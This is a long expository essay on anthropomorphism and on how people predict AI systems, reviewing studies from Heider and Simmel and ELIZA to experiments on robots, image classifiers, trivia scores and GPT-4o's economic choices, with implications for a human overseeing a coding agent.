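Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the actions of living things, nearly always people. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a girl.

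Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the "house" out of fear or for protection. The students had only movement to go on, and Heider and Simmel suggested that they saw a fight because of the sudden impacts and an alliance because the small triangle and the disc kept moving together. When a third group watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more than those of the people who had watched it forwards.

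Words, like movement, can lead people to treat a machine as a mind. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations by rearranging what the user had written. The program looked for a keyword, split the sentence according to a pattern attached to that word, and put the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could ask what made the user think it hated them. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption, as well as the knowledge and insight they attribute to the other speaker.

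Weizenbaum (1967) reports in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that people using ELIZA for the first time were told to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and that the replies quickly got worse when they dropped the role. His secretary had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because she may only have disliked having her employer read what she typed, as someone writing a diary would.

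Weizenbaum expected people to explain away a program's odd replies to protect their picture of it, until the excuses piled up or contradicted each other and the picture collapsed. In the view of the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, this happens quickly with ELIZA but not with current language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that better performance does not show that users are right about the machine, and may just strengthen the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its workings justify.

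### The three-factor account

People anthropomorphise some things and not others, and to varying degrees. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that this variation depends mainly on three factors: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how strongly a person needs to predict and control what is going on, and how much the person lacks company.

People know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge usually comes to mind first. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, an article on Epley's research, describes it as the only lens people have for viewing the world, and says that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make people apply it to that object. For a conversational AI, the main cue is language. Freire and colleagues point out that language ordinarily comes from people and expresses what they believe, intend and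 feel. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in text that only resembles what a mind produces, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. Coherence, emotional expression, apparent responsiveness and talk about oneself can all trigger it. When the coding agent writes "I checked the folder and found nothing", the reviewer sees several of these cues at once.

The account of this first factor would hold whether people then simulate or theorise. The knowledge that comes to mind could be the reviewer's familiarity with her own thinking or a set of principles about people in general.

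The need to predict is called effectance motivation. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter by Adam Waytz, traces the term to a 1959 paper by White, who used it for the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings by controlling, predicting and understanding them. Treating something as a mind serves this desire by immediately supplying an explanation. It can also be a sensible strategy, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. An observer assumes that a system is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

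*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) recounts Dennett's example of a person playing chess against a computer. The player could in principle predict the computer's moves from the physics of its parts (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). But the parts are too numerous, and the best chess programs are too complex for even their designers to predict moves this way. The player does better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. The same strategy adds nothing with a thermostat, because anyone can understand how a thermostat works.

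The coding agent is closer to the chess computer. The reviewer cannot predict its behaviour from billions of trained numbers, and she seldom has a full description of the software around them. If Epley and colleagues are right, overseers should be especially prone to anthropomorphism because their job is to predict the system, and the tendency should be strongest just after the agent has done something unexpected, which is also when misreading its behaviour would do the most harm.

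The need for company applies most obviously to people who use chatbots as companions. It matters less for a reviewer in a busy office, but the account implies that a lonelier overseer could see more mind in an agent than another overseer with the same information about it. Culture may matter too. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues of how people interpret scenes with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (roughly, that things can have spirits) were more inclined to attribute thought, but not emotion, to the robots. The pattern was reversed among Western participants.

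Some researchers of religion offer a more general explanation. Justin Barrett argues that people are too quick to detect agents because, for our ancestors, mistaking a windblown bush for a predator was far less dangerous than the opposite mistake. The consequences are not so lopsided for an overseer. If the reviewer attributes a fault in the search tool to the agent's carelessness, she may tell the agent to be more careful and leave the tool unfixed.

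### Experiments that change the cues

Thellman and colleagues studied whether people explain a robot's behaviour as they would a person's. They showed 90 Swedish-speaking university students eight captioned pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, doing things such as mopping the floor, lying about having cooked the dinner or breaking a glass. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated on seven-point scales how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven kinds of cause for it.

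Students gave the woman and the robot almost the same average rating for intentionality (4.14 and 4.16). They thought the robot had a little less control over what it did (4.08, against 4.61 for the woman). This gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.26), which is small by convention.

Only twelve of the comparisons between causes showed a reliable difference, and nine of those concerned goals or personality. Students found personality a less plausible cause of the robot's behaviour than of the woman's. For some mishaps, they found a conscious goal more plausible for the robot. The average rating for the broken glass was 2.5 for the robot and 1.6 for the woman. The paper's results and discussion contradict each other on whether students saw most of the robot's negative behaviours as more or less intentional than the woman's, but the overall averages fit only the claim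 that they saw them as more intentional. An overseer with the same tendency would be too quick to see accidents as intentional.

The captions may have produced some of the similarity. They said that Ellis "lies" or "is frustrated", so students had to accept that the robot could do these things before they could rate the causes.

Overseers also bring ideas about AI from elsewhere. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals. They found that people present AI as an ordinary software tool, a humanlike coworker or a companion. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such presentations change what people believe. In November 2024 they assigned 470 US adults without specialist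 knowledge of computing to watch one of three videos of under five minutes, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

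| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two averages by about half a point. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were also attributing capacities it had not mentioned. Even these viewers rated the emotional group near the bottom of the scale. That group, named from a statistical analysis of which ratings rose and fell together, also includes holding beliefs and having intentions, the states that mindreading relies on most. The machine and tool videos did not reliably lower attributions compared with seeing no video. Watching any of the three videos made people more confident in their ratings,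 which suggests that a short briefing can make an overseer surer of their picture of a system without correcting it.

Nine months later Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on beliefs. These participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Their answers matched Theta's about 77% of the time after the companion video and 74 to 76% of the time in the other groups, not a reliable difference. The machine video made people warier of self-contradictory answers. Its viewers accepted 57% of them, compared with 62% across all groups. A framing can therefore change how much mind people see in a system without much changing how they rely on it, at least for low-stakes questions.

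Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta's answers gave it lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was barely statistically significant. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so people probably credit a system with less intelligence after seeing it make mistakes.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants, that varied the description of an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the first, 254 participants read either that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals or that it could not. They rated the autonomous version much higher on a scale of mental capacities (d = 1.47) and also higher on sentience, the capacity to sense and feel (d = 1.30), although the description of its autonomy did not mention feelings. In the second, 256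 participants read that Corion either had or lacked senses and emotions. Describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mental capacities even more (d = 2.14) and also raised perceived autonomy (d = 1.64).

In the last two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, every participant received facts about both autonomy and sentience, and most of the spillover disappeared. On the same scale, the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to about 0.4, and the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell from 1.30 to about 0.25. People seem to assume that mental capacities come together when a description leaves some out, and largely stop when they are given the missing facts. A reviewer who hears only that her agent is "autonomous" may assume it is aware of things it cannot detect, and a list of what it can and cannot detect should help.

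The very large effects should be discounted somewhat, because participants who read that an imaginary machine feels pleasure and then rate it as able to feel are partly repeating what they read. Effects on broader attitudes were smaller. Reading about an autonomous machine made AI in general seem more harmful (d = 0.28 in the first experiment), while reading about a sentient one did so in only one of the three experiments that tested it. Descriptions can also make people see an AI as less human. Calling an AI a "black box" made people less likely to assume that tasks hard for humans are hard for it.

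### Social behaviour without belief

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond socially to computers without believing that computers have minds. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* summarises their framework, "computers are social actors", as the idea that social cues trigger automatic scripts that evolved for dealing with people and other social animals. A reviewer who types "please" to a coding agent may be following such a script without having formed any view of what the agent thinks.

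Under the framework, this differs from anthropomorphism, defined as the deliberate attribution of human features. The distinction is less sharp than that, because in Epley's account people's use of their knowledge about humans is also partly automatic. But it is still useful for interpreting behaviour. Politeness towards a machine, or reluctance to interrupt it, does not show that someone is predicting what it will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. People who correctly believe that the machine has no mind may also continue to respond to it socially. Later research suggests that these responses may develop with repeated exposure and may depend on how new the technology is, so results from early computers may not apply to people who have used chatbots for years.

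### Ascribing a state and believing in it

Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that research on this subject runs together four separate questions:

- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing those states help people predict what a robot will do?

People can describe a machine as if it had a mind without believing that it has one. A reviewer may say that an AI agent "thought the folder was off limits" and then, if a colleague asks, deny that it has thoughts at all. Thellman and Ziemke compare this to watching Donald Duck chase the chipmunks who stole his popcorn. The viewer follows the story by ascribing anger to Donald without believing he is really angry. Whether the agent actually has a mind is a separate question, and the reviewer may predict its behavior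 well or badly either way. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they predict its behavior.

One might object that anyone who sincerely says a machine believes something is to some extent committed to the belief being real, and that without that commitment, "it thought" is only a figure of speech. The difference may also affect how people act. A reviewer who treats "it wants to finish quickly" as a convenient fiction may drop it after one failed prediction, while one who takes it literally may look for excuses, as Weizenbaum described.

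Sorting the experiments by these questions shows that an overseer can learn little about prediction from them. Chen and colleagues asked how far language models possess various capacities, which mainly reveals what people think is real. Their participants gave low ratings for beliefs and intentions, but the same people might still ascribe them when explaining why an agent deleted a file. Thellman and colleagues came closer to measuring ascription, but answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2014 study by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say that a robot either "knew" or "identified" the location of a box. They preferred "identified", which doesn't imply a mental state.

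Wording may also explain why researchers disagree about which mental states people ascribe to robots. Gray, Gray and Wegner found in 2007 that people ascribe memory and planning to robots, but not experiences such as fear and pain. Sytsma and Machery found in 2010 that people deny robots only experiences that feel good or bad, and will say that a robot sees red. None of these studies tested whether ascribing mental states made people's predictions more accurate. That question matters most for oversight, and answering it requires evidence about how AI systems behave.

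### Brain imaging with robots

Brain imaging offers possible evidence on whether people simulate a machine. The most relevant studies concern the mirror system, a set of brain areas active both when a person performs an action and when they watch someone else perform it. Some simulation theorists take this overlap as a sign that people understand an action by partly reproducing it in themselves. Thellman and colleagues report that 2007 experiments by Gazzola and colleagues and by Oberman and colleagues found similar mirror activity whether people watched a robot or a human perform goal-directed actions, such as grasping a wine glass by the stem. Buccino and colleagues compared mouth actions by humans, monkeys and dogs, and found that activity declined as the animal's body became less like the observer's.

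These results fit the idea that people use their own capacity for action to recognise a robot's movements, and that bodily similarity helps. But they concern seeing what a hand or mouth is doing, which is very different from predicting another's decision by pretending to hold their beliefs and working out what one would decide. They also have little bearing on a coding agent, which has no body for the reviewer to watch.

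In 2012, Chaminade and colleagues scanned people's brains as they played rock-paper-scissors. They concluded that the brain activity associated with taking the intentional stance did not appear when the opponent was artificial. Thellman and Ziemke object that the researchers varied what participants believed about the opponent's nature, then drew a conclusion about whether participants ascribed mental states to it. Thellman and colleagues add that the game was very simple, and it may have given players little reason to think about an opponent's reasons.

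Chicago Booth's article describes a contrary result, in which thinking about objects engaged the same brain regions as inferring other people's mental states. Epley concludes that seeing a mind in an object may be more than a metaphor. But people would be inferring mental states whether they applied a theory of minds to the object or simulated it, so activity in those regions cannot show which they were doing.

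## Experiments on whether people put themselves in a machine's place

People's predictions about a machine might show whether they use their own minds as a model of it, which a brain scan cannot show. If they do, two people who see, know or prefer different things should expect different behaviour from the same machine, and each person's prediction should lean towards their own perceptions, knowledge or preferences. Researchers have looked for this, some more directly than others, by asking people to predict what a robot can see, how an image classifier will label a picture, how many quiz questions an AI will get right and how an AI will divide a sum of money.

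### What a robot can see

In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) adapted a false-belief test that psychologists have used with two-year-olds. Participants watched a video in which an experimenter put a ball into the left of two baskets in front of Pepper, a humanoid robot. The experimenter then drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the right basket. The robot then had to point to the ball, and an eye tracker recorded which of its arms each participant looked at just before it pointed. A look at the left arm meant that the participant thought the robot had missed the move.

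Thirty participants saw an opaque curtain. Only 13 looked at either arm in time, and 11 of those looked left, as if the curtain blocked the robot's view as it would a human's. Another 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. Ten looked at an arm, four at the left and six at the right, a split not statistically different from chance.

The participants had seen the ball move. Anyone who attributed this knowledge to the robot would have looked right in both cases, so most of those who saw the opaque curtain must have kept their own knowledge out of their prediction. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people instead assume a robot perceives much as they do. The evidence for this is thin. An opaque curtain blocks a camera as well as an eye, so someone thinking only about cameras would also have looked left. Participants were divided when the curtain was transparent, even though it would block neither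 an eye nor a camera. They had not doubted that the robot could see at all, since 20 of 22 looks went to the correct arm in a practice trial without the curtain. Ten looks are probably too few to show why they were divided.

A third group of 30 saw the opaque curtain again, but with containers that made distinctive sounds, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone. All eight usable looks went to the same arm, which the paper identifies as the left. Under the paper's scoring, this means participants thought the robot had not heard the move, but the paper concludes that they thought it had. One of these statements must be a mistake, and the result is not evidence either way until it is clear which one.

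Participants in the first two groups then watched the robot over five trials in which it did the opposite of what a human would do. It always pointed to the right place from behind the opaque curtain and always failed from behind the transparent one. Correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, then to 73%, 75% and 69%. Most of the improvement came after a single observation, which suggests that people do not hold firmly to their first assumption about what a robot can see. However, the correct arm alternated from trial to trial, so participants could also have learned the pointing pattern without changing their minds about what the robot could see.

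Telling people about the robot's senses had a less certain effect. In a final experiment with 65 new participants, those who had read a sentence about these senses (for example, that the robot could see through things opaque to humans) predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for those who had read nothing. The difference was reliable for the opaque curtain alone but not across all trials.

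On average, only 38% of participants produced a usable look per test trial, with a range of 27% to 53%. The study had 155 participants, but its main results come from groups of 8 to 13.

### Guessing a vision network's labels

An image classifier is a neural network that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list, often of 1,000 labels. An adversarial image is a picture designed to make a classifier go wrong. Some are ordinary photographs with small alterations. Others are patterns that look like nothing in particular to most people, although the network labels them "bagel" or "baseball" with more than 99% confidence. Asking people to predict these labels tests whether they can anticipate a classifier's behavior even when it seems very strange.

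In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told online participants about a machine that names what is in a picture but sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers. In the simplest version, participants saw 48 patterns and chose between two labels for each, the machine's own and one drawn at random from the other patterns' labels. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a harder version, they chose among all 48 labels, and 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition can be a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's errors.

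The 88% is a percentage of people, and it is little guide to how often each person chose the network's label. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that someone who guesses at random among 48 labels will match the network on one of the 48 pictures on average. A participant with two matches therefore counted as agreeing with the machine, and so did half of those with exactly one. By this measure, 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. They reanalysed the data and found that the average participant had matched the network on 10% of the pictures, or about five of the 48, compared with 2% for guessing. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. One that the network labelled "chainlink fence", for example, looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

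In the original study, Zhou and Firestone also gave the same pictures and the same 48 labels to a separate group, but asked them "What is this?" instead of asking them to guess the machine's answer. In the reanalysis, average agreement with the network was 10.0% in this group and 10.1% in the group that was trying to think like a machine. We would expect this result if people guessed the machine's answer by asking themselves what the picture looked like. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, likewise report that in their earlier work people tended to assume that an AI's decision process mirrors their own.

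The comparison is suggestive, but two groups can reach the same average with different answers. A better test would compare their choices picture by picture. If the group predicting the machine made the same mistakes as the group naming the pictures, that would be strong evidence that both were doing the same thing.

People can predict a network's labels from what they see only where the network responds to features that they notice too. Five new experiments by Dujmović and colleagues indicate how limited this overlap is. In one, they took ten of the patterns and replaced the random alternatives with labels for things that looked similar. For example, the network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and participants could now also choose "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". Agreement with the network was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8%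 when the alternatives were random. Participants seem to have been using colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, which works only if the other labels are unlikely. For static-like pictures that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was no better than chance overall and not reliably better for any single picture.

The last of the five used 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks had labelled the same way. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time. When the alternatives were similar-looking things, people agreed with a network only about 10% of the time, but agreed with one another more often. A person's own impression is therefore a better guide to other people than to a network, as we would expect from the similarity condition.

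Observers have no way to tell which images they will easily match to the network's label. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) gave participants ten images of the kind Zhou and Firestone had used, with ten labels to choose from. Agreement with the network ranged from 5% on one image to 59% on another, though the network was about equally confident about all of them.

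Most of these later experiments asked people what they saw in a picture rather than what a machine would call it. They measure how far human and machine vision overlap, and people trying to predict a network might reason differently. One of Zhou and Firestone's own experiments comes closer to testing this. Participants saw handwritten digits with a few altered pixels that made a network misread them, for instance a 4 that the network read as a 7. The obvious digit was not among the options, so they had to find another basis for guessing. According to the reanalysis, they matched the network 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance, so they had little else that helped when they could not use their first impression.

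### Scoring an AI's knowledge against one's own

Most people already have an opinion about whether computers know more than they do, and they can use it, as well as their own ability, to predict an AI's ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another agent, which was either an earlier participant or an "AI system". The researchers chose language models whose scores on each topic closely matched those of the earlier participants, so differences between the estimates for human and AI agents should reflect what people believe about humans and AI. Two thirds of the participants saw the true scores after each set, and the rest never did.

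Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. So they did not think of the AI as a copy of themselves, but they could still have used themselves as a starting point. A participant who felt she had done badly on a set might expect the AI to do badly too, but not as badly as she had.

Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The model takes the difference between ability a and difficulty d, θ = a − d, and converts it into a probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It then converts p, with some random noise, into a score from 0 to 12. If ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5 and the score should be about 6. If ability is greater by 1, p is 0.73 and the score should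 be about 9.

Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to the scores that participants expected. The letter a then stands for how able a participant thinks the other agent is, and d for how hard she thinks the questions are for it. They compared three accounts of where these numbers come from:

- **Same as self.** She uses her own perceived ability and her own sense of the difficulty, so θ = a(self) − d(self).
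- **Anchored on self.** She adds a gap, δ, to her own perceived ability on each topic but keeps her own sense of which sets are hard, so θ = a(self) + δ − d(self).
- **Independent of self.** She forms separate views of the agent's ability and of what is hard for it, so θ = a(other) − d(other).

The researchers fitted each account to a participant's earlier rounds and checked how well it predicted her estimates in the next round. The table gives the average logarithm of the probability that each account assigned to the estimate she made. Numbers closer to zero are better, and treating all 13 possible scores as equally likely gives −2.56.

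| Account | Person, true scores shown | AI, true scores shown | Person, no scores shown | AI, no scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as self | −2.69 | −3.36 | −2.68 | −5.80 |
| Anchored on self | −2.00 | −2.18 | −1.89 | −1.72 |
| Independent of self | −2.13 | −2.13 | −2.07 | −1.77 |

The pure self-projection account predicts participants' estimates less well than assuming nothing, and it performs much worse for AI than for people. When participants predicted another person, the anchored account fits best whether or not they saw the true scores. When they predicted an AI, the independent account fits best among those who saw its true scores, and the anchored account fits best among those who saw no scores. Both leads are small, at 0.05, which means that the leading account gave participants' actual estimates a probability about 5% higher.

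Kelly and colleagues conclude that people's views of themselves matter less when they judge an AI than when they judge another person. Two other measures of fit, which pool participants who saw scores with those who did not, also favour the independent account for AI. So does a simpler comparison: among participants who saw no scores, those who thought they had done badly on a set lowered their estimates for another person but barely changed their estimates for an AI. The conclusion is probably right, but the evidence doesn't rule out some anchoring when people know nothing about the particular system. Even then, participants need not be anchoring on themselves, because those who think a set of questions is hard for everybody would produce the same pattern.

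Participants expected a large gap between AI and human ability. On questions about cities, those judging a high-scoring agent put an AI's ability 1.72 above their own and a person's 0.79 above. The researchers translate these differences into increases of 27 and 16 points in the perceived chance of a correct answer. Feedback narrowed the gap but did not close it. After 16 sets, participants still rated the high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and the low-scoring AI about 0.2 points above its human equivalents.

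Participants also thought that an AI's abilities in different topics were much more closely related than a person's, when in fact the AI and human agents were about equally uneven. They did see that the AI was better at some topics than others, since a model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than a model with one general ability. The low-scoring AI correctly answered about 30% of the art and city questions, 52% of the video game questions and 62.5% of the mathematics questions. After the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though they had been underrating the AI on video games and mathematics. By the end, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

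This last error seems to come more from a theory that a machine is simply good or bad than from self-projection, since participants did not expect the same uniformity of other people. A reviewer who held this theory would think less of a coding agent's database skills after it searched carelessly, and more of them after it cleverly repaired a web page, though neither may be a good guide to those skills.

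The belief was reasonable enough to start with. The "AI system" was actually several language models, which the researchers had picked topic by topic to imitate the uneven knowledge of particular people. Participants had no way to know this, and a single model might have had a more even record. Their mistake was to change their minds too little after seeing the scores. The study's date also matters for interpreting the three-point lead. The models used in January 2023 did no better at trivia than selected humans, and the belief that an AI will win at trivia is much closer to the truth today.

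### Predicting an AI's choices

There is no correct number of tokens to give a stranger, so people predicting how many an AI will give cannot rely on a belief about how much it knows. People also differ widely in how many they would give themselves, which makes it easier to detect when they project their own choices onto the AI.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people in the United States to make nine choices for small amounts of real money, such as how much to stake on a gamble, how much to share with a stranger and whether to cooperate with another player. Participants then predicted the average choice that a language model, GPT-4o, had made when told to make the same choices for a busy user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average.

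He and colleagues describe a prediction with the following equation:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

The number ρ measures self-projection. When ρ is 0, a person's own choice has no bearing on her prediction, and when ρ is 1, it has its full effect. The number r measures how much of the real difference between the AI and people the predictions capture on average. When r is 1, they capture all of it. When r is 0, people expect the AI to choose as the average human does, which is a form of human projection.

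When asked to share 100 tokens, participants gave away 27 on average and GPT-4o gave away 49. Participants predicted, on average, that the AI would give away 32. That prediction covered about a fifth of the distance from 27 to 49, so r was about 0.2. For the same problem ρ was about 0.35, so a participant who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give three or four more. Over all nine problems, r lay between 0.08 and 0.20 and ρ between 0.15 and 0.49. One of the largest errors was in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where participants cooperated 57% of the time and expected the AI to do so 51% of the time, but it cooperated only 10% of the time.

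To check whether participants were simply repeating their own remembered answers, the researchers also asked them to predict how the AI would share 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves. People who had been more generous with 100 tokens still predicted a more generous AI. Their earlier sharing choice accounted for 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their choices in the gambles accounted for less than 4%. Participants seem to have projected something like their own generosity onto the AI, not just a number they had recently typed.

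Another 300 people made the same choices but predicted what other participants would choose. Averaged over the nine problems, people projected their own choices onto the AI almost as strongly as onto other people (0.87 times as strongly), with ratios from 0.63 to 1.24 on individual problems.

Participants were much less accurate about the AI. Their average prediction was wrong because they expected it to choose like a typical human. Self-projection does not explain this error, because a generous person's overestimate of generosity and a mean person's underestimate cancel in the average. Participants who used AI at least two days a week projected themselves about as much as the others and predicted its choices no better.

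The two kinds of projection may be connected. Generous people tend to think others are generous too, as the false consensus effect implies. If they also think that an AI chooses as people do, they will expect a generous AI without putting themselves in its place. He and colleagues suggest this as one cause of self-projection. Their data cannot separate it from direct projection, because no participant predicted both the AI and other people. If every participant predicted both, an experiment could show whether a person's own choice still helps to predict their forecast for the AI once their forecast for people is known.

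He and colleagues also work out how self-projection can mislead someone deciding whether to delegate a choice to an AI. Suppose the AI does exactly what the average person would want, and a user's loss is the square of the distance between the AI's choice and her ideal one. A user whose tastes lie 16 units from the average will lose 16² = 256 if she delegates. With a ρ of 0.4, she expects the AI to come 40% of the way towards her, so she expects to lose only (0.6 × 16)², or about 92. If her alternative is to follow her usual habit without studying the case, at an expected loss of 100, she will delegate and lose 256. Another user, whose tastes lie 17 units from the average, expects to lose about 104 by delegating, so she keeps to her habit and loses 100. Her slightly more unusual tastes protect her because they lead her to expect a greater loss from delegating than from her habit.

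GPT-4o is now an old model, and the values of r would probably differ for a newer one. He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer, because it depends on differences between the people making the predictions and not on what the AI actually chooses.

### Projection onto people and onto machines

Bonezzi and colleagues found in 2022 that people project their own understanding of a decision more onto humans than onto algorithms. This doesn't conflict with the ratio of 0.87, because their finding is about whether people feel they know how a decision was made, while the ratio is about which decision people expect. A person can find an AI's workings completely obscure and still base her estimate of its answer on the number she would choose, because she has nothing better to start from.

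*Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, an older study by Levin, Saylor and colleagues, also found that people distinguish between humans and computers. The researchers gave 33 people six short scenarios about a man, a robot or a computer with a camera and a lifting arm. In one scenario, the man or machine reaches twice for one of two objects, and then the objects change places. Participants predicted whether the next reach would be for the same object, which would imply a goal, or for the same location. They gave the answer that implied a goal 59% of the time for the man, 45% for the robot and 38% for the computer. Only the difference between the man and the computer was reliable. The researchers also described the computer in more mechanical language, which may explain part of the difference, and each group had only 10 to 12 people.

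The tests of perception and labelling cannot distinguish self-projection from human projection, because almost all participants had ordinary eyesight. A participant who thought "I couldn't see through that" made the same prediction as one who thought "people can't see through that". Researchers could separate the two by recruiting people whose senses differ. It would be good evidence of self-projection if colour-blind participants expected a classifier to confuse the same colours they do, even though they knew most people don't. The experiments on trivia and on choices are more informative because their participants differed in what they knew and wanted.

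In those two experiments, people used themselves as a guide more when they had less other information about the AI. Participants believed that computers are good at facts, and once they could see how an AI was doing, their estimates of its score had little to do with their own. Few people have a settled belief about how many tokens an AI will give to a stranger, and participants' own choices clearly shaped their predictions about this. We would expect these results from a simulator who starts from herself and adjusts for known differences, but also from a theorist who fills the gaps in her theory with her own beliefs and preferences.

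The practical risk for the reviewer is the same on either view. She has probably seen enough of the coding agent to have some opinion of its skill. She is less likely to have an opinion about how it handles customer records that don't fit the new format, but she knows how she would handle them herself.

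## Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

The reviewer would not give the database job to a trainee who had missed the twelfth place, because people who fail at easy work usually fail at hard work too. She can reason the same way about the coding agent without imagining herself in its position, as long as she assumes that what is hard for people is hard for the agent. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) worked out what follows from this assumption and looked for evidence of it in three experiments.

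### What an easy failure means

In one model, a person assumes that each agent, human or AI, has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and that each task has a single level of difficulty. As in the equation that Kelly and colleagues used for trivia scores, the agent's chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the task's difficulty. In such models, a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard.

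Suppose the reviewer thinks a new agent is equally likely to have high or low ability. A high-ability agent would succeed at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a low-ability agent at 60% and 10%. The agent then fails an easy task. High-ability agents do this 5% of the time and low-ability agents 40%, so the chance that this one has high ability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. If it had failed a hard task instead, the chance would be 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90), or 36%. The table also gives the success rate she should then expect on another hard task.

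| What she has seen | Chance of high ability | Expected success on a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% |
| Failure on an easy task | 11% | 14% |
| Failure on a hard task | 36% | 24% |
| Success on an easy task | 61% | 35% |
| Success on a hard task | 83% | 43% |

One easy failure cuts her forecast for hard tasks by half. This is correct reasoning about an agent whose abilities really do line up in this way. It can go wrong with an AI system because she is judging "easy" by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty that a person perceives for an AI as

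perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree of human projection. They derive this from a person who has a vague impression of what the AI finds hard and combines it with a first guess based on people. The vaguer the impression, the more weight the first guess should get. Projecting heavily onto an unfamiliar system may therefore be quite reasonable, and Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether it is a bias.

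### Predicting answers to school mathematics

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty was a poor guide to an AI's success. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults recruited online. They measured a question's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to over 90. ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, answered 82% of the questions correctly and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones.

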